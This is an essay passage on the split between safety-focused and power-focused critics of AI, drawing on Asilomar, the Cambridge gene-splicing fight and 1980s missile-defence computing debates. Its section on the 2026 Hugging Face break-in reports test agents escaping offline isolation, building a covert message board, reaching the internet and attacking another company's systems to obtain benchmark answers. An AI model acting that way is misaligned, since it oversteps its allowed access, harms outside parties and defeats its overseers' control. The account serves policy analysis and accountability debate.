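# Safety critics and power critics of AI in Silicon Valley: how the two camps formed, allied and split

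## What do the safety critique and the power critique each claim?

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) in and around the technology industry have long disagreed about what makes it dangerous. The safety critique is that the main danger is a system that fails, escapes control or serves someone who wants to do harm. The power critique is that the main danger is who owns and directs the technology, and what it lets them do to others. Each critique comes from more than one group. AI ethicists, antitrust lawyers, populists, libertarians and some safety researchers all make the power critique, often against one another, and many people hold some version of both.

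A common form of the safety critique, the reliability argument, holds that nobody should build or use a system that they cannot trust to work. Better engineering could in principle answer that argument but not the power critique, because a system that does exactly what its owners want may be all the more dangerous to everybody else. Many safety critics write about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would count as such a loss, so the term also covers some of what power critics fear.

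### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, AI policy analysts mostly classified the dangers of AI by whether someone intended harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this approach and tried to revise it. They define misuse risk as the possibility that people will use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when someone makes fake videos to disrupt politics or uses a drone as a flying bomb. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. People who worry about misuse look to biotechnology for ways to control dangerous knowledge. Those concerned with accidents want engineers to build systems that humans can inspect and that keep working in unfamiliar conditions.

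Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories identify only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on that step too. Their main example was the European railway system of 1914. On one well-known reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither category covers the case.

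This kind of harm is called structural risk. It arises from how a technology changes incentives and competition, without any single failure or culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed testing for it by asking whether the danger would have stayed about the same if one actor had behaved better, for example if a criminal had been kinder or an engineer more careful. If so, the cause lies in the situation. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may help more than asking who set off the slide.

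AI and the structures around it shape each other. AI can help states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles, for instance, which would tempt even a defensive government to strike early in a crisis. Structures also shaped AI at Uber, where a test car killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit.

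The Uber crash was an accident in the ordinary sense of the word, but its causes were structural. *Thinking About Risks From AI* therefore does not treat structure as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, states that structure is a perspective on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is "structural". One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed.

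### Krueger's objection

The AI safety researcher David Krueger went further and wanted to drop the division between accident and misuse altogether. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that both words mislead about who is responsible. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses the people who built and released the system. Krueger thought they should have known better and that some of them surely did. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the catastrophe. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept a little existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless deployment by default, as with any unregulated technology whose harms fall on outsiders, and he compared most existential risk from AI to climate change.

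The replies under the post were mostly about the word "accident". John Wentworth said he associated it with painfully obvious risks that no one had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to excude people from blame, since it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without talk of structure people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

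Steven Byrnes said he needed a word to distinguish two stories about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. In the first, AGI kills everyone against its operators' wishes, and in the second, its operators want it to. Newcomers kept assuming he meant the second, however often he said otherwise. Rob Bensinger added that if critics used "recklessness", which another commenter had proposed, engineers would ask themselves whether they felt reckless, decide that they didn't, and stop listening.

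Krueger later added that he objected less to the two words than to their use as an exhaustive pair, and Byrnes agreed with him on this. They still disagreed about the words' connotations. A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed five finer legal grades: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the actor knows there is a chance of harm; negligence, where the actor should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected the actor to know. Most of what worried Krueger falls under the middle three. A safety critic who uses those terms has begun to talk about managers and their duties as well as machines, which is partway to the power critique.

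### Structural risk without concentrated power

Structural risk can lead to concentration of power, the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands with weakening checks on it, and the two are easily confused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolistic markets among the possible structural effects of AI. If the technology gives large firms a growing advantage of scale, small firms disappear even if nobody cheats.

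AI can become more dangerous without power becoming more concentrated. If two equally strong laboratories each cut a month of testing because the other might, the danger rises but power stays divided as it was. Byrnes gave a more extreme example in his exchange with Krueger. Two countries at war each tell an AGI to win, and between them the systems wipe out humanity, so nobody gains power. Each system did the kind of thing its generals had asked for, and Byrnes would not call either side's conduct misuse.

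Power can also become concentrated without a race or a malfunction. Bensinger mentioned global totalitarianism as a small but real risk even if researchers solve the alignment problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The danger would then come from the people who control the systems. This distinction matters for policy because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Merging two rival laboratories would end their race but leave one owner, and breaking up a monopoly to spread power might start a race.

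### One case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. The systems were agents, programs built on a language model that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but could not name its owner, and OpenAI identified itself as the owner five days later.

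Most of the known sequence of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. In May and June OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they found that they could use a shared internal software store to leave files for one another and reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. In early July security staff repaired the store, which incidentally wiped the files the agents had been using as a message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

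In ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, a model must find and exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the test also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attacks gained them nothing.

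This looks first of all like an accident, because the agents exceeded the scope of their task without being told to. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had traced the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the remedies are technical. OpenAI promised better isolation, automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, and training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. It also reported that its ordinary ChatGPT safeguards, which it had not applied in these tests, can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked for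 independent investigations of root causes, which firms could not supply by themselves. The Decoder reported that researchers would need deep access to carry them out.

Krueger's complaint about the word "accident" applies here. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals. A month earlier, in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had called the episode evidence of a "huge blind spot in AI policy". On the legal scale, "accident" in the strict sense stops fitting once staff had seen disallowed internet access in late May. Whether negligence or recklessness fits better depends on who knew what. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the message board or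 grasp what it meant.

The case is a poor example of misuse, since nobody at OpenAI set out to attack Hugging Face. People who worry about misuse fear criminals having the same ability, and OpenAI itself warned that others may use it deliberately. The argument soon turned to open weights, the publication of a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that open models were three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack, that users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and that no one can recall the copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for government tests of all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release.

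Yet Hugging Face had investigated the intrusion with a Chinese open-weights model because a closed model refused to help. Nvidia, the chip maker, cited this when it formed an alliance of dozens of companies for open defensive tools. On this view, defenders who depend on another firm's model also depend on that firm's permission. This is a power critique, although Nvidia has its own interest in making it, since it sells chips to nearly everyone who would run open models.

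A structural account would start with the fact that Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed that summer that its agents had gone online and taken steps no one had approved. Companies test for hacking skill to learn what safeguards a model needs, and they turn some safeguards off during the tests because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards rather than the model's skill. If every leading firm does this while trying to keep up with the others, replacing one careless manager changes little, and the remedy is a rule or a slower pace that binds them all. OpenAI wrote that its own pause after the break-in came at significant cost and delay, which a firm bears alone if its rivals carry on. This account is still an inference, since nothing OpenAI has published shows that competition was why its staff restarted the tests in July.

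Power critics ask who was in a position to decide. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) counted 64 days from the first internal sighting to 29 July, when the last copy of a model still running was discovered. By their reconstruction, on 27 June a monitoring alert led researchers to the message board, and staff advised that the run did not need to stop. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and some 700 joined the attack. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" presents a series of management decisions as the behaviour of a machine and gives the company a defence.

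They also claim that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction gives that claim some support, but the reduction was not complete, and the company measured it after the event, on a kind of attack it had already studied for weeks. A safety critic can accept every date in their chronology and still think that the next model may defeat safeguards that would have stopped this one.

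Their case is stronger on disclosure. The public knows about the break-in almost entirely from reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small outside team that OpenAI let in. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's own inquiry. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, pointed out that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, warned that the authorities and the public may never hear about some incidents that laboratories notice.

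The remedies here are legal and political. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) asked Congress to investigate, and by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He did not go beyond requesting evidence from OpenAI, which was responsible for the break-in at his company.

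The two critiques depend on different facts in the story. If the agents had stayed inside their test, the safety critic would have had little to report, but the power critic could still have asked why a private company may build and try out such attackers without telling anyone. The safety critic's complaint would still apply if a public laboratory had run the same agents under close supervision with the same result, but much of the power critic's would not.

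### The groups of 2026

The people making these arguments fall into roughly six groups. The safety camp consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of its money and many of its recruits come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The ethics camp works mainly on present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and corporate control. Some of its members make the distraction argument against the safety camp, which is that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention and money from those harms. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few rules.

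Populists on the left and right, who have sometimes joined forces, distrust the companies themselves. Proponents of the "normal technology" view, named after a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

| Group | Main fear | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety camp | Loss of control over AI, or its use for mass killing | Safety research, mandatory testing, a slower pace or a pause |
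| Ethics camp | Bias, surveillance, exploited workers, corporate control | Accountability for systems already in use |
| Accelerationists | Lost benefits, and defeat by China | Few rules and fast construction |
| Left populists | Rule by "oligarchs" at workers' expense | A pause, a ban on superintelligence, a tax on AI firms that feeds a public fund |
| Right populists | Job losses, the industry's political power, harm to children and tradition | Slower development, a national regulator, cutting China off from American AI |
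| "Normal technology" authors | Careless deployment, and drastic policy built on speculation | Ordinary regulation and stronger defences |

News organisations drew several such maps in September 2026, when calls for a slowdown reached national politics. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* has no heading for the left, so it lists the socialist senator Bernie Sanders under "Populist right", as the partner of the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. It separates effective altruists from "safetyists" because the effective altruists supply the money, but it includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for decades that AI could end humanity, among the effective altruists.

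The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts executives on a scale from "slow down" to "speed up", and politicians by whether they would regulate. The version reprinted in Business Standard includes no AI ethicists. It places Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who says the real danger is AI in the hands of a few companies, "in the middle", because the scale measures only speed, not views on ownership. It places Amodei at the slow end, although many power critics consider the head of a leading AI company part of the problem whatever pace he recommends.

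Accelerationists make a power critique too. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to the American factions despite its title, reports that they accuse safety campaigners of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit, and critics on the left accuse the same companies of it.

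## Did the gene-splicing debate of the 1970s divide its critics in the same way?

Critics of gene-splicing in the 1970s made both the safety critique and the power critique, but they had not yet divided into camps, and often the same biologist made both. The dispute was over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies the foreign genes as it multiplies, and may also produce what they code for, such as human insulin.

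*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over gene splicing to Janet Mertz, a graduate student under Paul Berg at Stanford. In 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz dropped the experiment, though not only because of the hazard. As a student at MIT, she had heard the biologist Ethan Signer ask who would decide how to use such techniques and on whom. She later said that society, not scientists, should judge whether a discovery benefited society.

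By 1973 new methods had made gene-splicing easy. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria drug resistance not already found in their species, or that would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Everybody seems to have complied, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

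The moratorium was meant to last until an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The participants voted to let most research resume under containment, which could be physical (sealed laboratories) or biological (weakened strains unlikely to survive outside). They set out four levels of precaution for experiments of increasing risk, and a further class that nobody should do yet. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on these discussions. The guidelines set laboratory levels from P1, the least restrictive, to P4.

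### What the organisers left out

The organisers' account, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, lists five subject areas, four biological and one covering "ethical and legal concerns". None dealt with weapons, the alteration of human genes or commercial ownership. Most of the 155 participants were scientists. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning gene-splicing research, and experts on its hazards. They said that limiting attendance would allow the frankest analysis of the risks.

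David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the military use of gene-splicing. Yi, following the historian Sheldon Krimsky, writes that the organisers thought the ethics and politics of altering humans could obscure the technical discussion. They had briefly considered inviting Signer, but he proposed to talk about eugenics and control over the direction of research, and they did not invite him.

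Public debate had been much broader in the 1960s, when the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller recommended cloning outstanding people. Brandt argues in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) that Asilomar narrowed that debate. Part of the motive was to keep politicians out. GMWatch, a campaign site, quotes Baltimore in 1974 describing the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive.

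The ban on discussing weapons may have done more harm than the organisers knew. Soviet biologists at the meeting had already agreed to develop biological weapons in return for funding, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). However, one of the conference's working groups warned of military uses and recommended an international ban.

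Few participants knew that commercial ownership was an issue, so nobody had to exclude it from the discussion. In November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on gene-splicing techniques developed by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed the moratorium letter. Berg knew about the application and, by one historian's account, worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about the application during the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

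### The open letter from Science for the People

Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists that grew out of the antiwar protests of the late 1960s, was not represented at Asilomar, but its Genetic Engineering Group in Boston wrote to the participants. The library record of the *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* lists eight contributors besides the group: Fred Ausubel, Jonathan Beckwith, Kostia Bergman, Luigi Gorini, Kaaren Janssen, Jonathan King, Paolo Strigini and Annamaria Torriani. Several were working biologists. Beckwith had helped isolate a single gene in 1969 and used the occasion to warn the public about genetic engineering.

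The group argued that laboratories affect a "larger community" and that "decisions at this crossroad of biological research cannot be made without public participation", as Scheffler reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). Ten years later, Bergman recalled in the group's magazine, *Science for the People*, that they had wanted the meeting to discuss what the technology would be used for and who had the right to control it.

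In Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976), a sister group objected to self-regulation. It argued that research directors had acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" on experiments in which they had a stake, without consulting epidemiologists or the laboratory workers most at risk.

The same article set eugenics aside and focused mainly on hazards, on the grounds that few people would ever receive a gene implant but everyone was exposed to the risk. It cited 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick. Computer scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s also emphasised reliability over politics in their arguments.

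In Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA*, published in 1977, Beckwith wrote that his Harvard laboratory had decided not to use the technique, although the experiments he and his colleagues had in mind posed no danger to health. He did not want to contribute to a technology that he believed would harm society, an objection that better containment could not have addressed.

### Cambridge, 1976

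The two arguments came together when Harvard decided to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's review. Then a newspaper story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

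At packed council hearings that summer, Vellucci asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Science for the People warned that its exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. These arguments were about power as well as hazard, because residents of industrial East Cambridge had long complained that others placed dangerous workplaces near their homes without asking them. The law also linked the two concerns, because a city could do nothing about patents or eugenics but could use its broad public health powers to intervene against a hazard.

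The council imposed a moratorium, which lasted three months according to Scheffler and six according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. The resulting ordinance banned P4 work, and a proposal to ban P3 work too failed by one vote. Baltimore told MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

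The board said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its remit, but insisted that scientists should not settle questions of risk among themselves. Park and Thacher, both members of Science for the People, thought the board had proved that laypeople could judge experts. They regretted that it had not asked who stood to gain from the technology, but it could hardly have done that when the city had set it up to protect public health.

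The alliance became national in March 1977, when Science for the People joined environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth in the Coalition for Responsible Genetics Research. The coalition had more than 500 members and called for a moratorium until the public had held its own inquiry. At a forum in Washington that month, protesters carried a sign reading "public debate before private profit".

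### The patent and Genentech

Efforts to profit from gene splicing were already well under way. Five weeks after Asilomar, the patent office provisionally accepted most of Stanford's claims to the technique, and in April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with it. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money.

Some of the sharpest objections came from the inventors' collaborators. John Morrow, whose work with frog genes had shown that bacteria could copy animal DNA, asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent methods that the NIH had largely paid for. Cohen replied that he would gain nothing personally, and that the income should go to a university rather than to businesses. When he was challenged again at a symposium in 1976, he said that Stanford would require companies that licensed the patent to follow the NIH guidelines,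 implying that private ownership would make the technology safer.

Yi finds little evidence that the gene-splicing debate divided its critics in the same way. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and destroyed them later. A participant observer in Boyer's laboratory there wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

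Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking one from an animal. This was quicker, and it also avoided the unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA that the safety rules were meant to contain, so the company was not simply evading them. By September 1978 its scientists had produced insulin in bacteria, and the drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

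These events support the power critics' claim that commercial interests were shaping the research while the official debate was about containment. They also support a safety argument, because competition gave researchers a reason to ignore precautions. But they do not show that the organisers held the conference to protect a business. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen told Stanford in 1976 that he would not object if it gave up the patent.

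### When the feared hazards did not appear

No disaster followed, and scientific support for restrictions declined. At a conference in June 1977, most of the molecular biologists present said publicly that earlier warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated. The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. In 1985 the biochemist Ross Feldberg wrote in Science for the People that the hazard question was largely "a dead one", and that scientists who raised it risked their careers.

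In the same issue, Bergman partly blamed the group's own strategy. Some members had hoped that joining the safety debate would win time for a debate about military use, commerce and human genetics. Instead, the urgent question was always whether a particular precaution was adequate, and the wider debate lost "precious time". Both writers doubted that new evidence had justified the looser rules. Bergman thought researchers had closed ranks, and Feldberg pointed to competition with Europe and Japan. They had been on the losing side, though, and the absence of accidents had made their case harder to press.

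Local politics followed the safety record less closely. In 1981, six years after Asilomar, residents of Somerville, next to Cambridge, helped drive away the Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company. When it moved on to Boston, hundreds of people came to hearings, where some questioned the motives of "venture capital bandits". But in Cambridge, no resident turned up in 1982 to oppose an expansion by another company, Biogen. The city had lost much of its manufacturing, and a new state law limited what it could raise from residential property taxes. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's plan to move to Cambridge, Vellucci told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company there.

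Biogen had come to prefer Cambridge's strict rules because they were settled, while those in neighbouring towns were unpredictable. By arguing about hazards, residents had won inspections and waste controls, which the companies helped pay for, but they had no say over patents or which drugs the companies developed. Jobs and tax revenue then gave residents much less reason to ask for more.

A new issue could still revive the alliance. In 1985 the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science for the People that 200 scientists had signed a petition against an army laboratory in Utah for testing biological agents. Baltimore, who had kept weapons off the agenda at Asilomar ten years earlier, was among the laboratory's critics.

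### The defence of Asilomar

Grace credits the organisers with stopping promising experiments before anyone was hurt, writing rules that could loosen as evidence came in, and making laboratories safer at a time when many newcomers did not know how to handle microbes. The feared organisms never appeared, but this does not prove that the caution was a mistake, because a small chance of a large catastrophe can justify precautions. Four non-scientists did take part in the meeting. One of them, writing for the Genetic Literacy Project in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), recalled that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous germ escaped. Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025) that the safety protocols that resulted from the meeting are still in force in the United States.

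One can also defend the narrow agenda. The organisers doubted until the last day that the meeting would agree on anything, and it probably could not have if it had also had to settle eugenics and germ warfare. That is a good reason to discuss hazards separately, but it does not justify letting the scientists decide how much risk the public would bear, which was the open letter's main complaint.

### How AI researchers took it up

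Grace studied whether efforts to prepare for the dangers of AI were unrealistically ambitious. She looked for earlier cases in which people had acted against a new and complex risk with little chance to learn from mistakes. Asilomar fitted fairly well, with two large differences. Eminent biologists led the effort in 1975, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while the dangers of AI were expected to be fifteen or more years away.

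She mainly judged the scientists by whether they had foreseen the danger correctly and would have averted it. She noted that they had excluded social and military questions. She also listed the avoidance of government regulation among the consequences and said it might have merits from the scientists' point of view, whereas Science for the People had seen it as the problem.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. The meeting produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which cover much of what the biologists had left out. Under them, AI should benefit as many people as possible, its economic gains should be shared broadly, and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Under two others, control of very advanced AI should not be used to subvert the civic processes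 on which society depends, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

The biologists had produced rules for particular experiments, which the NIH could enforce by withholding funding. The AI principles are much broader, but had no funder or regulator to enforce them. They do not specify who should own advanced systems or how the gains would reach everyone else. The principle on human control covers whether people choose to delegate decisions to machines, but not which people get to choose. Science for the People's objection to self-regulation would also apply here, since many of the people who drew up and signed the principles worked in AI themselves.

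## Why did computer scientists of the 1980s argue about reliability rather than politics?

Computing had critics of both kinds long before the Asilomar AI Principles. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in the late 1940s that automatic factories would put masses of people out of work. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, so that the union could prepare. That letter was about who would lose from machines that worked well. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he described a danger that applied no matter who owned the machine. People who hand a task to a machine too fast for them to interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

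Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain decisions, such as a judge's, to computers, even if computers could make them well. He also asked who wanted machines that understood speech, and suspected that governments would use them to listen to telephone calls. Physics Today reported that he was one of some 40 MIT professors who asked in 1985 for an inquiry into changes in the university's academic atmosphere. Missile-defence money was arriving on campus at the time.

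Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the main group of computer scientists to oppose military computing in the 1980s, named an award after Wiener. But in public it mostly argued that the military's computers were too unreliable to trust.

### The choice of the technical case

CPSR began in October 1981 as a discussion group on a message system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs its history from archives and interviews. PARC had a reputation as a place to do computing research without military money. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, early in his career and now worried about nuclear war.

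Some CPSR members had campaigned before. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, had belonged to Computer People for Peace, which organised computer workers across the country in the late 1960s and early 1970s. CPSR modelled itself mainly on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war.

Members disagreed about how far to copy the doctors. In discussions often led by the PARC anthropologist Lucy Suchman, they asked whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured the technical case. The general statement he circulated in 1982 made both arguments. It deplored the use of members' skills to build weapons that added more to the shared danger than to security, but a newspaper advertisement that year warned only that a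 computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a congress of antinuclear doctors, suggests why Smith preferred the technical case. It begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon. Officers dismissed the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

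Computer scientists were then developing ways to prove mathematically that a program was correct. Smith argued that such a proof could not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers first make a simplified model of the world, then write both the program and a specification of what it should do in terms of that model. The proof shows only that the program meets the specification. Suppose the specification requires two numbers that multiply to give C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, so someone who enters 14 hoping for 2 and 7 gets 1 and 14. Smith wanted his colleagues to call a program that meets its specification "relatively consistent" rather than "correct".

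The proof does not cover how the model relates to the world, and the designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model. Simulations have the same gap because programmers build them from the same kinds of models. Smith said anyone could understand these limits. A listener could accept them without sharing his politics or distrusting the Pentagon, which is a good reason to present them first.

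CPSR also had practical reasons. Its members did not share an ideology, but people of different politics could work together on the technical case. As a non-profit, it could not lobby for particular laws. Military money supported much of American computer science, and some members lost opportunities by speaking out. A major computer conference refused CPSR a booth. Computer scientists who said their own products were unreliable were arguing against their profession's financial interests, and Finn and DuPont think this gave them much of their credibility.

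Much of the profession did not want a political argument. Since the Vietnam War, some computer scientists had asked bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery to speak out against military uses of their work. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) found that a group of computer scientists rejected those calls in a public statement in 1984. The signatories took a narrow view of their responsibilities and wanted to restore confidence in computers after official studies had warned how vulnerable society was to computer failures.

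CPSR nevertheless supported one lawsuit that was directly about power. In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued the American defence secretary with CPSR's advice and endorsement. Under a policy called launch on warning, the United States could fire its missiles when computers reported an attack, before anyone had confirmed it. Johnson argued that the policy unconstitutionally delegated Congress's power to declare war. The false alarms made his case more urgent, but his constitutional claim did not depend on the computers being unreliable.

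### Parnas's argument against missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to find ways of shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and related technology. Its first goals were a driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle-management system for aircraft carriers. In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected that AI systems, like all computer systems, might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated. They therefore opposed using AI for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

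The most detailed case against SDI's software came from outside CPSR, from David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada. He had worked on American military software for years, had never objected to defence research in general, and sat on a panel advising SDI on computing. He resigned from the panel in June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. He published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), writing in the preface that his conclusions did not depend on political judgements.

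He started from a difference between software and older engineering products. An analogue device such as an amplifier behaves continuously within its normal range, so a small change in input produces a small change in output, and engineers have the mathematics to rule out surprises. That mathematics does not apply to a computer, which can be in an enormous number of separate states. Chip designers get round the problem because a chip consists largely of copies of small units that they can test exhaustively. Software seldom has such repetition, and nobody can test all its states.

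Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error. They test it, release it once new errors turn up slowly enough, and keep fixing it while it is in use. Parnas mentioned programmers the Navy flew to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

A missile defence would allow almost none of this:

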